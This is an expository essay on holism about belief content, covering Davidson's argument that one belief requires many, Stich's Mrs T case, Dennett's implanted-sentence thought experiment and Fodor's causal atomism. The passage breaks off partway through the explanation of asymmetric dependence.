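# How Many Beliefs Does a Believer Need? Moderate and Strict Holism about Belief Content

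## What is a belief's content, and what does holism say about it?

Holism about belief content is a family of views in the philosophy of mind on which what a belief is about depends on what else the believer believes. On the opposite view, atomism, a belief can have its content regardless of the believer's other beliefs. The dispute grew out of mid-twentieth-century work on language and scientific evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) traces the matching doctrine about word meaning to W. V. Quine and, slightly earlier, Carl Hempel. The dispute bears on whether two people who disagree about much can still share a belief, and on whether an animal with no language and a narrow life believes anything.

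"Belief" has a wide sense in this literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* explains that a person believes something, roughly, whenever she takes it to be the case or regards it as true. She need not be thinking about it at the time or have any doubt about it. People believe that they have heads, though they seldom think about it.

Suppose Anna sees a cat run up an oak and believes that the cat is in the oak. The content of her belief is what she takes to be the case, namely that the cat is in the oak. Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, describes content as what a thought is about or represents. It is usually given by a that-clause. Anna could also fear or hope that the cat is in the oak, and these different attitudes would have the same content as her belief. Philosophers call all such states propositional attitudes.

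Anna's belief that the cat is in the oak draws on at least the concepts of a cat, an oak and one thing being in another. The same concept can figure in many beliefs, as the concept of a cat does in her belief that cats scratch. The content of her belief about the oak entails that the cat is in a tree, because the cat cannot be in the oak without being in a tree. Anna may also conclude that a dog has been in the garden, or that somebody will have to fetch a ladder, though neither follows with certainty. A belief's inferential role is the whole pattern of inferences, certain or merely likely, that lead to it and from it. This role excludes effects that have nothing to do with meaning. Block (1998), in *Holism*, gives the example of a depressing thought that lowers someone's immunity. The thought causes the illness, but the thinker has not inferred the illness from it.

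### Atomism, molecularism and strict holism

Nobody in the debate denies that Anna has thousands of other beliefs and reasons from one to another. Philosophers disagree about how many of these beliefs and inferences determine that her state is the belief that the cat is in the oak, rather than some other belief or no belief.

Atomists hold that none of a belief's content depends on the believer's other beliefs. They usually explain content by a link between the mind and the world. Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, sets out the version defended by Jerry Fodor, a leading atomist. On this version, an inner symbol means *horse* because horses reliably cause it to occur, and would do so in other circumstances too. This explanation involves no other symbol. Likewise, Anna's concept of a cat gets its content from cats, whatever she believes about them. Fodor had to add many refinements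 to allow for mistakes, since a fox at dusk can also cause the thought of a cat, but they leave the basic idea in place.

Molecularists answer that content is determined by a small part of the web, which people with otherwise different opinions can share. Block's examples are mostly about words. A molecularist might say that "bachelor" means a man who has never married, or that to chase is to try to catch. For "and", the relevant part of the web is two inferences, one from "p and q" to "p", and the other from "p" and "q" taken separately to "p and q". Molecularism might require Anna to believe that oaks are trees, or something similar, but it would not require her to believe anything in particular about the price of milk.

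On the strict form of holism, even beliefs about the price of milk help determine the content of a belief about squirrels. This seems less strange if inferential role fixes content, because inferences connect one subject to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a chain from "squirrel" through "animal" and "koala" to "Australia". Even a belief about buildings has some link to squirrels, since a squirrel is not a building.

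Ludwig gives the strict view a precise form, which he calls content holism. His definition covers every kind of thought, but he allows a version restricted to belief, and restricted in that way it has two parts:

- (a) the believer has very many beliefs, with different contents;
- (b) the content of each of these beliefs is the content it is partly because of its relation to the content of every other.

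His own word in (b) is "individuated". He calls one kind of thing individuated in relation to another when standing in the right relation to the other is conceptually necessary for being that kind of thing. So (b) is a claim about what it is for a belief to have a given content, not just a claim that Anna's beliefs influence one another.

Ludwig deliberately chose "every other" over "some other". The weaker wording would also cover a range of intermediate positions, and a critic who refuted the extreme one might think he had refuted them all. Under the stronger wording, two people can share one thought only if they share all their thoughts, and if Anna hears the post arrive and forms a belief about it, she no longer has the belief about the cat that she had a moment before. Ludwig doubts that anyone has seriously held this view, and he argues that it contradicts itself. He defines it because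 critics of holism often seem to have something like it in mind.

### How many beliefs, and what fixes each one

Part (a) is about how many beliefs a believer must have, and part (b) is about what fixes the content of each. Writers on holism easily confuse the two, partly because of the vocabulary that Fodor and Ernest LePore introduced in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992).

That vocabulary sorts properties by how many things must have them if anything does. LePore (1996) gives examples in *Reflexions sobre l'holisme*. Being a rock is an atomic property, because there could be a world with exactly one rock in it. Being a sibling is "anatomic", because there could not be just one sibling, though there could be just two. Being a number is holistic, because a world that contains one number contains many. Anatomism about belief is the claim that nothing could be a belief with content unless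 something else were too, and holism is the claim that many other things would have to be.

Ludwig objects that "robust anatomism", his name for the claim that there must be very many contentful states, is not sufficient for holism, though he regards it as necessary. A philosopher might think, for example, that nothing counts as a believer until it has a thousand beliefs, because simpler creatures never behave in ways that call for talk of belief. The same philosopher might think that causal links to things such as cats and oaks fix the content of each belief separately. Part (a) would then hold without part (b). This position is not atomism as Fodor and LePore define it, but it is atomism about content by Block's definition, on which a belief's content does not depend on the rest of the web. A creature could also satisfy (b) without (a) if it had only three beliefs and each depended for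 its content on the other two.

If certain facts fix a result, the same facts always give the same result, but different facts may give that result too. Yen (2017), in *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration*, illustrates this with Newton's second law, F = ma. Mass and acceleration together determine force, yet doubling the mass and halving the acceleration leaves the force unchanged. A philosopher can therefore say that Anna's other beliefs help to fix the content of her belief about the cat without saying that every change in them would alter that content. Ludwig's part (b) goes further, because it ties the content of each belief to the particular contents of all the others.

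### Three strengths of dependence

"A belief needs other beliefs" is ambiguous in another way. Write B(p) for "the believer believes that p". The sentence can then mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

- **Some others, whichever they are.** Necessarily, if B(p), then B(q) for some q other than p.
- **Some from a related group.** Necessarily, if B(p), then B(q) for some q in R(p), where R(p) is a range of other propositions whose subject matter is connected with p.
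- **Particular named ones.** There is a specific q, other than p, such that necessarily, if B(p), then B(q).

LePore calls the weakest claim weak anatomism and the strongest strong anatomism. They differ only in where "some q" stands, but the weakest does not imply the strongest, just as needing an opponent to play tennis does not mean that everybody has to play the same person. In Anna's case, the strongest claim might require her to believe that oaks are trees. The claim about a related group would let her small nephew share her belief that the cat is in the oak even if he has never heard the word "tree", provided he believes that the oak is something to climb. Each of them would have a suitable supporting belief, but they might have none in common. The weakest claim would require only that the nephew have some other belief, even an unrelated one about soup.

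A full atomist rejects all three claims and holds that a belief can have its content whatever else, if anything, the believer believes. Anatomism, as Fodor and LePore officially define it, is only the weakest claim. Molecularism is harder to place because its expositors describe it differently. For Ludwig, a molecularist holds that a thinker must have *some* attitudes from a range with related contents, so the dependence is on a group. Block's example of "bachelor" looks more like dependence on particular beliefs, and so does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of "kill", whose meaning a molecularist might tie to "cause" and "die". A strict holist applies the strongest claim to every other belief the thinker has, so nobody could share Anna's belief about the cat without sharing all her other beliefs too.

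Which objections apply depends on which of these versions of holism is being defended. For example, a critic might describe someone who believes that the cat is in the oak but doubts that oaks are trees. This is a counterexample to the claim that the first belief requires believing that oaks are trees, but not to the weaker claim that it requires some related beliefs or other.

### Holism about evidence

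Much of the appeal of holism about content comes from a doctrine about how experience tests beliefs. In a widely quoted passage of *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) argued that statements about the external world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". He compared our beliefs as a whole to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When experience conflicts with them, at least one belief must be revised, but experience alone does not settle which.

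Anna goes out with a ladder and sees no cat. She may give up her belief that the cat is in the oak, or she may keep it and decide that the leaves are hiding the cat or that her eyes are worse than she thought. Her observation conflicts with a group of beliefs taken together. Quine granted that in ordinary cases people revise the obvious belief; his example was the statement that there are brick houses on Elm Street. He explained this by a natural tendency to disturb their whole system of beliefs as little as possible.

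In *Evidential Holism*, Morrison loosely defines evidential holism as the claim that evidence supports or counts against entire theories and never single claims. Versions differ on how large a unit evidence bears on. In 1951 Quine wrote that the unit was "the whole of science", but by 1981, Morrison notes, he had retreated to "more modest chunks".

Anna's evidence could bear on her beliefs as a group even if each belief had its content by itself. Getting from holism about evidence to holism about content therefore takes a further premise. Block supplies the traditional one, the logical positivists' doctrine that the meaning of a sentence is its method of confirmation. If that doctrine is true and only whole theories can be confirmed, then only whole theories have meaning. Quine took a similar step when he called it misleading to speak of the empirical content of an individual statement. Someone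 who rejects the positivist premise can accept holism about evidence without accepting it about content. Fodor and LePore did more or less that. They attacked the arguments for holism about content but, in a passage that Morrison quotes, judged most of the doctrines about evidence "probably right".

Ludwig makes the same distinction about the evidence for what somebody thinks. An interpreter trying to work out Anna's beliefs must judge a whole set of attributions by how well it fits everything she says and does. People choose between theories on any subject this way, including theories about comets. This does not show that comets are logically interdependent, so it does not show that the contents of beliefs are either.

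### What "moderate holism" means

As Block remarked, everyone seems to favour a different definition of meaning holism, and definitions of moderate holism vary too. Hans-Johann Glock, who uses the idea to defend the possibility of belief in animals without language, holds that a belief needs some web of other beliefs, which may be small and may differ with the belief and the creature. Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, holds that all of a believer's beliefs help to fix each content but that many different sets of beliefs can fix the same one, much as different exam and homework marks can add up to the same final grade. *Holism, Concept Individuation, and Conceptual Change* applies the term "moderate holism" to a theory of scientific concepts, and Morrison uses "moderate" for holists who think that evidence bears on units smaller than the whole of science.

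Glock's version and Jackman's are easy to confuse because both reject the extreme view. But Glock limits how many other beliefs a belief requires, while Jackman says explicitly that limiting which beliefs count is not what makes a holism moderate. Suppose Anna also believes that her aunt lives in Leeds. Glock can say that this belief does not affect the content of her belief about the cat. For Jackman it contributes to that content, however slightly, though she could change her mind about the aunt without changing what she believes about the cat.

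## Why did Davidson think that one belief requires many others?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) set out his case for holism about belief in reply to an example that Norman Malcolm had used in the early 1970s, in *Thoughtless Brutes*, to show that dogs think. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, but swerves and disappears up a maple instead. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so it rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. People watching would say, "He thinks that the cat went up that oak tree", and Malcolm held that they would almost surely be right. It seems natural to explain the dog's mistake by saying that it has a false belief.

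Davidson had already discussed Malcolm's dog in *Thought and Talk* (1975), where it was chasing a squirrel. He granted that it is easy to credit the dog with a belief about where the squirrel is, but thought that crediting dogs with beliefs smacks of anthropomorphism. *Thought and Talk* argued that thought and language depend on each other. Many readers were not persuaded, as Davidson later admitted, and he tried again with a different argument in *Rational Animals* (1982), reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001).

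Davidson began by asking what exactly the dog would have to believe. The oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight, and it may also be the tree that the cat climbed the last time the dog chased it. Does the dog believe that the cat has climbed the oldest tree in sight, or that the cat is back in its tree from last time? Davidson found it hard to make sense of these questions. They make sense when asked about Anna, who saw a cat run up an oak. If she has no idea how old the trees are, she believes that the cat is in the oak but does not believe that it is in the oldest tree in sight, although they are the same tree. Belief reports are semantically opaque, which means that replacing one description of a thing with another description of the same thing can turn a true report into a false one. Davidson treated opacity as a mark of propositional attitudes. If nobody can say which replacements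 would make the report about the dog false, it is doubtful that "thinks" has its usual meaning in that report.

A defender of the dog can answer that the words "that oak tree" are only the speaker's way of pointing at the tree. We should then report that the dog thinks, with respect to that tree, that the cat went up it. Davidson replied that the new wording spares the speaker from finding a description that the dog would accept, but still implies that the dog has some way of picking the tree out. He then asked what way that could be, and whether the dog could even believe that the thing in front of it is a tree. His answer to this last question is the argument for a web of beliefs. Couto (2022) separates it from the argument about opacity, and someone could indeed think that the oldest-tree test is unfair to dogs and still accept that no creature has a belief about a tree without many other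 beliefs.

### The argument in steps

Davidson presented the argument in running prose. It can be set out like this:

1. A belief is the belief it is because of its content. Believing that the cat went up a tree differs from believing that it went up a drainpipe because only the first is about a tree.
2. A belief is about a tree only if the believer has the concept of a tree, and nobody has that concept without many general beliefs about trees.
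3. Beliefs have logical relations to one another, and a belief's place among these relations is part of what makes it that belief. The believer must therefore have other beliefs that fit with it.
4. The supporting beliefs have contents as well, so they need support of the same kind.
5. Hoping, fearing, wondering and intending need the same background. Nobody can fear that the cat went up the oak without the beliefs about cats and oaks that she would need in order to believe it.
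6. So a creature with any propositional attitude at all has a large set of beliefs, and most of them cohere.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Davidson's examples of the general beliefs are that trees grow, need soil and water, bear leaves or needles, and can burn. He wrote that if a creature believed nothing of this sort, there would be no reason to identify its belief as being about a tree, "much less an oak tree".

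Davidson held that a creature can tell one kind of thing from others without having a concept of it, so a dog's ability to tell trees from other things does not show that it has the concept of a tree. His example in *The Emergence of Thought* (1997) was that mice are very good at telling cats apart from trees, lions and snakes, but he denied that this gives them the concept of a cat. He thought a creature has that concept only if it understands what it would be to judge something to be a cat when it is not. It must also have the concept of an animal, or at least of a physical object that continues to exist, moves freely and has sensations. Atomists reject these requirements and hold that a reliable link between cats and some inner state can be enough for a thought about cats.

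Step 3 is about logic. If Anna believes that the cat is in the oak, then her belief rules out the cat's being on the ground and implies that something is in the oak. A state with none of these connections would not be the belief that the cat is in the oak. Davidson concluded that a believer must have "a largely correct logic", by which he meant a pattern of beliefs that logically cohere. He did not think this required perfect rationality, and pointed out that Frege and Quine, both great logicians, each wrote a book based on an inconsistent system. But he thought that an inconsistency shows up only against a background of beliefs that do fit together. He called irrationality a disturbance of reason rather than a lack of it, so on his view a snail, which cannot reason, is not irrational.

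Davidson never stated step 4 as a separate premise, but he needed something like it to get from a few supporting beliefs to a great many. He said that wherever we start with the dog, we "very soon" reach beliefs that the first one seems to need and that we have no idea how to look for in a dog. If the dog believes that trees need soil, it presumably has some beliefs about soil, and so on. This need not go on forever, because Davidson also held that beliefs support one another, and two beliefs about trees and soil could each be part of the support for the other. The steps leave open how many beliefs such a circle must contain. In 1997 Davidson wrote that it makes no sense to suppose a creature with "only one or two beliefs", which is a fairly modest claim. In 1982 he wrote of "a dense network" and "a world of further beliefs". He gets from the modest claim to the large one mainly through his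 choice of examples, which are the beliefs of an adult human who knows what trees are. Glock later accepted that a belief needs a web but denied that the web has to be this big.

In the 1997 essay, Davidson also argued that the dependence in step 5 runs in both directions. Other attitudes need beliefs, but a creature without desires could hardly have beliefs either, because an essential feature of beliefs is that they affect behaviour, and they do so together with desires. He added that desires have contents of their own, and that to want something is to want something to be the case. If a man says he wants an apple, and someone points to one on the tree and tells him he has got it, he will explain that he wanted it to be in his hand or in his basket. So besides beliefs about trees, the dog would need to want it to be true that it catches the cat.

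### Which other beliefs?

Davidson sorted the supporting beliefs into three kinds:

- Some are general but plausibly empirical, such as the belief that cats can scratch or climb trees.
- Some are particular, such as the belief that the cat seen running a moment ago is still in the neighbourhood.
- Some are logical.

He gave no example of the third kind. A belief that the cat cannot be both in the oak and out of it would fit, but it is odd to count this as another of Anna's opinions, alongside those about cats. His next remarks suggest a weaker requirement, that her beliefs should be logically coherent, whether or not she has any beliefs about logic. The difference matters for animals, because a dog that stops searching the oak once it sees the cat in the maple may satisfy the weaker requirement, though no one would say it has a belief about contradiction. In 1997 Davidson added that beliefs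 must also be related as evidence, with some counting in favour of others. Anna's belief that the leaves are shaking, for example, should make her more confident that the cat is up there.

In both essays Davidson said that there is no fixed list of beliefs a person must have about trees or cats. This puts his claim between weak anatomism, on which any other beliefs will do, and strong anatomism, on which a believer needs particular ones. Ludwig reports that Fodor and LePore found the weak version of little interest and thought holists intended the strong one. Davidson did not, at least for the general and particular beliefs. He thought that a believer needs many related beliefs but that these may differ from one believer to another, so a critic cannot refute him by finding someone who thinks about trees without knowing that they need water.

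By Ludwig's definitions, this makes Davidson look more like a molecularist than a strict holist, although Ludwig notes that many writers regard him, with Quine, as one of the "arch holists". Davidson used "holism" freely, and Ludwig doubts that he always meant the same doctrine by it. One sentence in *Rational Animals* does sound strict: a thought "cannot be relocated in the network without becoming a different thought". If every new belief shifted the position of all the others, then every new belief would change all of them. But if a thought's position consists of its logical relations to other propositions, it can stay the same while the thinker changes her mind about which of those propositions are true. The belief that the cat is in the oak implies that something is in the oak, whatever Anna decides about the maple. On this reading, the sentence doesn't commit Davidson to strict holism.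 The reading also fits a remark by Davidson that Malpas quotes in *Davidson's Holism*: "My form of holism is mainly a logical constraint." Malpas himself prefers a more far-reaching holism and says that he is going beyond what Davidson published.

### Believers and their interpreters

Davidson's views about the web were closely tied to his account of how people understand one another. He imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language and has only the speaker's behaviour and surroundings to go on. In the stock example, which Couto repeats, the speaker says "Gavagai" and points to a rabbit in the grass. The interpreter may guess that the word means "rabbit", but only if she supposes that the speaker believes a rabbit is there, and her evidence for that belief is partly what he said. Since she cannot work out the meanings before the beliefs, she assumes from the start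 that the speaker is mostly consistent, and mostly right about the obvious things around him. Davidson thought that she must make this assumption, which philosophers call the principle of charity, because she could not understand the speaker at all without it.

Explaining what people do works in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes someone who flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes the switch will turn it on. The explanation makes sense of the movement by fitting it into a wider system of attitudes. If he also believed the bulb was missing, the explanation would fail unless the interpreter found another belief or desire to repair it.

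All this describes the interpreter's method, and Ludwig's point about comets applies to it. Judging a theory as a whole does not make the things it describes interdependent. An atomist can therefore accept everything Davidson said about interpreters. She can agree that we find out what Anna thinks by trying out whole systems of belief, and still hold that each belief in the system gets its content separately, from its own link with the world.

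Davidson moved from one claim to the other within a few lines. In *Rational Animals* he first wrote that *we* identify thoughts, and tell them apart, only by locating them in a network. He then wrote that each belief requires a world of further beliefs "to give it content and identity". The first statement is about people who attribute beliefs, and the second is about beliefs. Interpretationism can fill the gap. It is the view that having beliefs consists in being correctly interpretable as having them, in the light of one's behaviour as a whole. With its help the argument becomes valid:

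- A creature believes that p if and only if the best interpretation of its behaviour as a whole attributes to it the belief that p.
- Any interpretation good enough to attribute the belief that p also attributes many related beliefs.
- Therefore any creature that believes that p has many related beliefs.

There is good evidence that Davidson accepted something like the first premise. He wrote that an observer needs good reason to think that there is a very complex pattern of behaviour before she attributes even a single thought, and then added that unless there actually is such a pattern, "there is no thought". In a later essay, *The Irreducibility of the Concept of the Self* (1998), he said that people's speech and behaviour have the meaning they do "because of how they hang together". Marcia Cavell, introducing Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), gives what looks like his underlying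 reason, which is that we have no other concept of what beliefs and desires are "really" like, against which the best possible interpretation might turn out to be mistaken. He thought minds differ from comets in this respect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, demands for consistency and coherence apply to our thinking about physical events but not to the events themselves. They do apply to attitudes themselves, because a set of states with no coherence would not be a set of beliefs.

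Davidson denied that this made him a behaviourist. He did not think that beliefs could be defined in terms of behaviour, or that anyone could list the evidence necessary or sufficient for a given thought. He also allowed that people normally know what they believe without observing anything. He assumed only that an observer in favourable conditions can tell what someone thinks, which is weaker than the first premise above. A doctor in favourable conditions can tell whether a patient has measles, but nobody concludes that having measles consists in being correctly diagnosable. A reader can therefore accept Davidson's assumption without accepting interpretationism.

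Even if interpretationism is true, it follows only that beliefs come in groups, not that they help give one another their contents. The best interpretation might still assign each belief its content according to what causes it. Davidson himself thought that attitudes get their content both from their relations with other attitudes and from their relations with the world through perception, and that in the simplest cases a belief is about whatever typically causes it. This is also why he said that much of the supporting web must be *true*, because mistaken beliefs get their content from a background of true ones. To show that relations among beliefs also matter to content, he needed step 2, the claim that having a concept involves having general beliefs. That claim is about what it takes to think of something as, say, a tree, and a philosopher could accept it without being an interpretationist.

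### Does the web require language?

Language does not appear in any of the six steps. Davidson believed that only a creature with language shows a pattern of behaviour complex enough for thought, but he did not claim that the web argument proves this. He thought the considerations about opacity and general beliefs suggest only "that there probably can't be much thought without language". The stronger conclusion follows from the web argument only if we add the premise that no creature without language could have a web of the required size. How plausible that premise is depends on the size. It is quite plausible if a believer needs beliefs about what trees live on, but much less so if she needs only a few beliefs about what can be climbed and where cats go.

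The difficulty of telling what a dog believes does not supply the missing premise either, since the dog might have beliefs that nobody can identify precisely. Couto argues that Davidson never denied that animals without language think, and claimed only that we can never confirm that they do. This is a reasonable view of what the web argument shows by itself, but as an account of what Davidson believed it is hard to reconcile with *The Emergence of Thought*, where he says that dogs "do not have beliefs, or any other propositional attitudes". It also fits poorly with interpretationism. On that view, having a belief consists in being correctly interpretable as having it, so an animal cannot have a belief that no interpretation could ever support, however good the evidence.

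Davidson knew that he was arguing against common practice. People explain what dogs do by talking about what the dogs believe and want. He admitted that this works for dogs and even for frogs "much as it does for people", and that we have no general and practical alternative. But he distinguished being justified in giving such an explanation from its being true. Suppose someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles watches one follow an aeroplane. She may have no better explanation than that the missile wants to destroy the plane and believes it can do so by moving as it does. Davidson said that she would be justified but wrong. He knew better because he knew that people with that desire and those beliefs had designed and built the missile.

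The comparison shows that talk of beliefs can be useful without being literally true, but not that this is the case with dogs. We can explain the missile's behavior better by citing its designers' beliefs, whereas dogs have no designers. Davidson pointed out two other differences: many animals behave far more like people than missiles do, and we often have no better way of explaining what they do. In 1997 he suggested that the problem lies partly in our vocabulary. We have words for nature without minds and for fully developed thought, but none for what comes in between, so we describe simple animals and very young children with words that imply too much. He said that to show these words are false of animals, he needed to find something that thought requires and only language supplies.

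### The concept of belief

Davidson argued that to have any beliefs, a creature must have the concept of a belief, and that to have that concept it must have language. Malcolm had made a similar distinction, holding that a dog can think that the cat went up the tree but cannot have the further, reflective thought that it thinks so. Davidson's view was that a creature incapable of such reflective thoughts cannot have the simpler ones either.

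He supported the first step with an example about surprise. A man believes that he has a coin in his pocket, then empties it and finds none. To be surprised, he must notice a contrast between what he believed and what he now sees to be so, which involves a belief about a belief, namely that the earlier one was false. Being startled by a loud noise, by comparison, requires no beliefs about noises. Davidson claimed that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises of this kind, not that every thought comes with a thought about itself. The weak point is that beliefs can apparently change without any such reflection. When Malcolm's dog gives up on the oak and runs to the maple, it may simply have replaced one belief with another. Davidson granted that this would not amount to surprise, but he said little about why a believer must be capable of anything more.

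Donald Weiss had tried to describe a creature that reflects on its beliefs but has no language: Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth and grows up alone while people watch him through one-way mirrors. Arthur heats a piece of unfamiliar metal and tries to hammer it flat, as he does with other metals, but it doesn't flatten. He paces, sits staring for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson complained that Weiss's vocabulary begs the question, but he agreed that surprise is the right thing to look for, and that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and reflects on them. So if behaviour alone could show surprise, Arthur would have the concept of belief without having language, and the second step would be false.

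For that second step Davidson argued that the concept of belief brings with it the concept of objective truth, because a belief can be right or wrong about how things are. People who talk to each other have this concept, because they can disagree about something only if they take themselves to be speaking of the same world. Davidson also had to show that talking is the *only* way to get the concept, but he wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this." Instead he offered an analogy with someone who could never move from one spot. That person would know in which direction things lay, but would need to observe them from a second place to work out how far away they were. Similarly, he suggested, two creatures who respond to an object and communicate about it can each come to think of it as being a certain way whatever either of them believes. In *The Emergence of Thought* he conceded that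 fish in a school and monkeys with different alarm calls for snakes, eagles and lions already respond jointly to each other and to the world. He held that only language turns this into thought, but again he did not try to prove it.

The two arguments are easy to confuse because Davidson sometimes included the conclusion of one among the premises of the other. When he listed what someone must believe or know to believe that she is seeing a cat, he included what a cat is and what seeing is, and added that "above all" she must recognise that she may be wrong. A set of beliefs that meets this last requirement already contains a belief about belief. Someone who thinks that animals have beliefs can accept that a belief about a cat requires other beliefs, and ask for a separate reason to think that these must involve the idea of being mistaken.

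## Could there be a mind with only one belief?

Davidson thought it made no sense to suppose that a creature had only one or two beliefs. Atomists have to disagree. Bilgrami defines atomism as the claim that a subject could have just one belief-content. He adds that Fodor, who thought Locke and Hume had bad theories of meaning, praised them for at least allowing this. The two sides have argued mostly through imagined cases, though one of the best-known cases concerns a real woman.

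### Mrs T

Stephen Stich described Mrs T in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book on folk psychology. She worked for his family when he was a child. As a young woman she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she still often told the story and explained how it had affected the politics of the day. In her seventies her memory began to fail, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. At first she forgot recent things, such as where she had left her knitting. Later she forgot the difference between the Senate and the House, and then what a president does and who George Washington was.

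Some weeks before her death, when asked what had happened to McKinley, she could still answer, "McKinley was assassinated." But she did not know whether he was alive or dead, or whether an assassinated person dies. She had forgotten what dying is, and couldn't say whether she had died herself. When the questioner asked about McKinley again, she gave the same answer.

Stich asked many people whether Mrs T still believed that McKinley was assassinated, and nearly all of them said no. He used their answer against the theory that beliefs are sentences stored in the head, and that what a sentence would cause in combination with other possible thoughts determines which belief it is. Suppose the disease erased Mrs T's other stored sentences one by one but left "McKinley was assassinated" intact. If someone restored the others, it would interact with them as before, and she would again conclude that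 McKinley was dead. Its causal potential is the same as when she was well, so the theory implies that she still has the belief. If most people are right that she doesn't, what she believes must depend on which other beliefs she actually has.

Stich admitted that he had idealised the story by treating Mrs T's illness as pure loss of memory, and he warned that intuitions about what people believe often change with the framing of the question. But Mrs T had more than one belief, since she presumably knew that somebody was talking to her, and she said that she used to know the answers. She lacked beliefs about death and about McKinley. Her case therefore supports the claim that a belief needs others *on related subjects*, at least when it is about something as complicated as an assassination. It is less clear that a simple belief, such as that there is a red thing ahead, would need the same support.

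Two of Stich's other examples suggest that isolation is a matter of degree. In the first, a man called Paul somehow acquires one sentence from a scientific theory of the distant future, but no other part of the theory. The sentence says that hydrogen atoms are "single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers", and Stich thinks it hardly counts as one of Paul's beliefs. In the second, Stich's eight-year-old son says that E = mc². The boy knows something about science, but Stich was strongly inclined to think that his belief was radically different from the one he would express in the same words if he studied for another decade or two.

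### The brother in Cleveland

One can also try adding a belief without its supporting beliefs, instead of taking the supporting beliefs away. Daniel Dennett proposed a thought experiment about this in his essay *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975) and retold it years later in Big Think's *Why We Can’t Think Outside the Belief Box*. Suppose that the brain stores beliefs as sentences, and that a neurosurgeon writes into yours the sentence that you have an older brother living in Cleveland. (Researchers have since tried something comparable with language models.) After you wake up, someone asks whether you have any siblings, you say that you have an older brother in Cleveland, and they ask his name.

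Suppose a surgeon tries to give you a single new belief, that you have a brother, and someone asks you about him. You might make up an answer, such as that his name is Alfonso and he drives a taxi, much as people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, fill gaps in their memory. But then the surgeon has given you something that produces many beliefs. Or you might wonder why you said you had a brother, since you are an only child, in which case the supposed belief disappears as soon as you think about it. You might also keep parroting "I have a brother", even while adding that you are an only child. Dennett denies that this last state would be a belief about a brother. He concludes that beliefs come in systems, unlike written sentences, which can exist on their own.

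The second outcome is not as clear as he makes it sound. People often give up a belief once they notice that it conflicts with others, and we do not usually conclude that they never held it. Perhaps you did believe for a few seconds that you had a brother. You also have trouble with the surgeon's sentence because you already have thousands of beliefs about your family. If the surgeon had written that a man named Alfonso drives a taxi in Cleveland, you might have accepted it without difficulty. The experiment shows that a new belief has to fit with the beliefs already there, but not what would happen in a mind that had none.

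It does show that storing a sentence is not the same as believing it. Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1981), which reprints the essay, gives a more ordinary example. Dennett remembered a line from Chekhov's *Three Sisters* in which a character reads in a journal that Balzac was married in Berditchev. He thought it was probably true, and would answer "Berditchev" if offered a thousand dollars to say where Balzac was married, yet he would not call it one of his beliefs. That is debatable, because an opinion one would act on for money looks at least like a weak belief. The reverse case, a belief without a stored sentence, is more convincing. Someone tracking the shell that hides the pea in a shell game always has a belief about where the pea is, but it is hard to suppose that the brain keeps writing "left", erasing it and writing "centre". If beliefs need not be stored sentences, a creature without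 language may have them, and Dennett says that our ordinary notion of belief allows for this.

Glock's argument that beliefs come in groups doesn't depend on surgery or on sentences. He argues that behaviour rich enough to show that a creature has a belief involving concepts always shows that it has more than one. If Malcolm's dog barked whenever it smelled a cat and did nothing else, we would have no reason to say that it believed anything about where the cat was. We have better reason when it searches the branches, waits at the foot of the oak and leaves on seeing the cat in the maple. But its waiting is as much evidence that it believes the cat is still up the oak as that it believes the cat went up there. So the evidence may support no beliefs or several, but it is hard to describe evidence that would support exactly one.

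An atomist can reply that this concerns only what we could find out, and that a creature might have a single belief that nobody could detect. But beliefs are supposed to do something, and a creature that can use one belief will soon have others. Dennett points out that a system that draws conclusions from stored sentences cannot rely only on more stored sentences about what follows from what, because it would need further sentences to apply those. A believer therefore needs some ability to infer that is not another belief. A creature with this ability that believed the cat was in the oak could also conclude that something was in the oak. Whether that is a second belief depends on how one counts, but an atomist who wants to be sure of only one has to imagine a creature that infers nothing.

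### How could one state mean "cat"?

The atomist's best candidate for a lone belief is a belief about something a creature can simply detect. Fodor's causal account of content refined an earlier one by Fred Dretske. *Coping with informational atomism* (Jacob, 2020) explains that, on Dretske's theory, a symbol carries information about dogs if dogs cause the symbol to occur by a law of nature. Fodor started from what he called the Crude Causal Theory, which Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) discuss in *Staving Off Catastrophe*. It holds that a symbol expresses a property if, by natural law, all instances of that property cause the symbol and nothing else does.

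When Anna thinks of cats, a symbol occurs in her that we can call CAT. If cats and only cats cause CAT, then CAT means *cat*. Fodor also thought that believing something is having the right symbol in one's head in a certain way, and that hoping for it is having the same symbol there in a different way. These claims allow for a creature whose only symbol is CAT and whose only belief is that there is a cat nearby.

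Fodor knew that the crude theory was too simple. "All" is too strong, because horses in ancient Athens do not cause anyone now alive to think of horses. "Only" causes worse trouble. Suppose Anna sees a small dog in the dark and thinks that it is a cat. CAT now has two kinds of cause. If a symbol means whatever causes it, then CAT means *cat or small dog in the dark*, and Anna was not mistaken, because the animal was one or the other. The same happens with any other mistake, since whatever causes the mistake becomes part of what her symbol means. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is an "either-or"). It threatens the whole approach, because a state that could never be wrong would hardly be a belief.

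Fodor's solution was that mistakes depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses do not depend on mistakes. He called this asymmetric dependence. For Anna's symbol it works like this:

1. Cats cause CAT, and small dogs in the dark also cause CAT.
2. Imagine that cats stopped causing CAT. Small dogs in the dark would stop causing it too, since they do so only because they look like cats.
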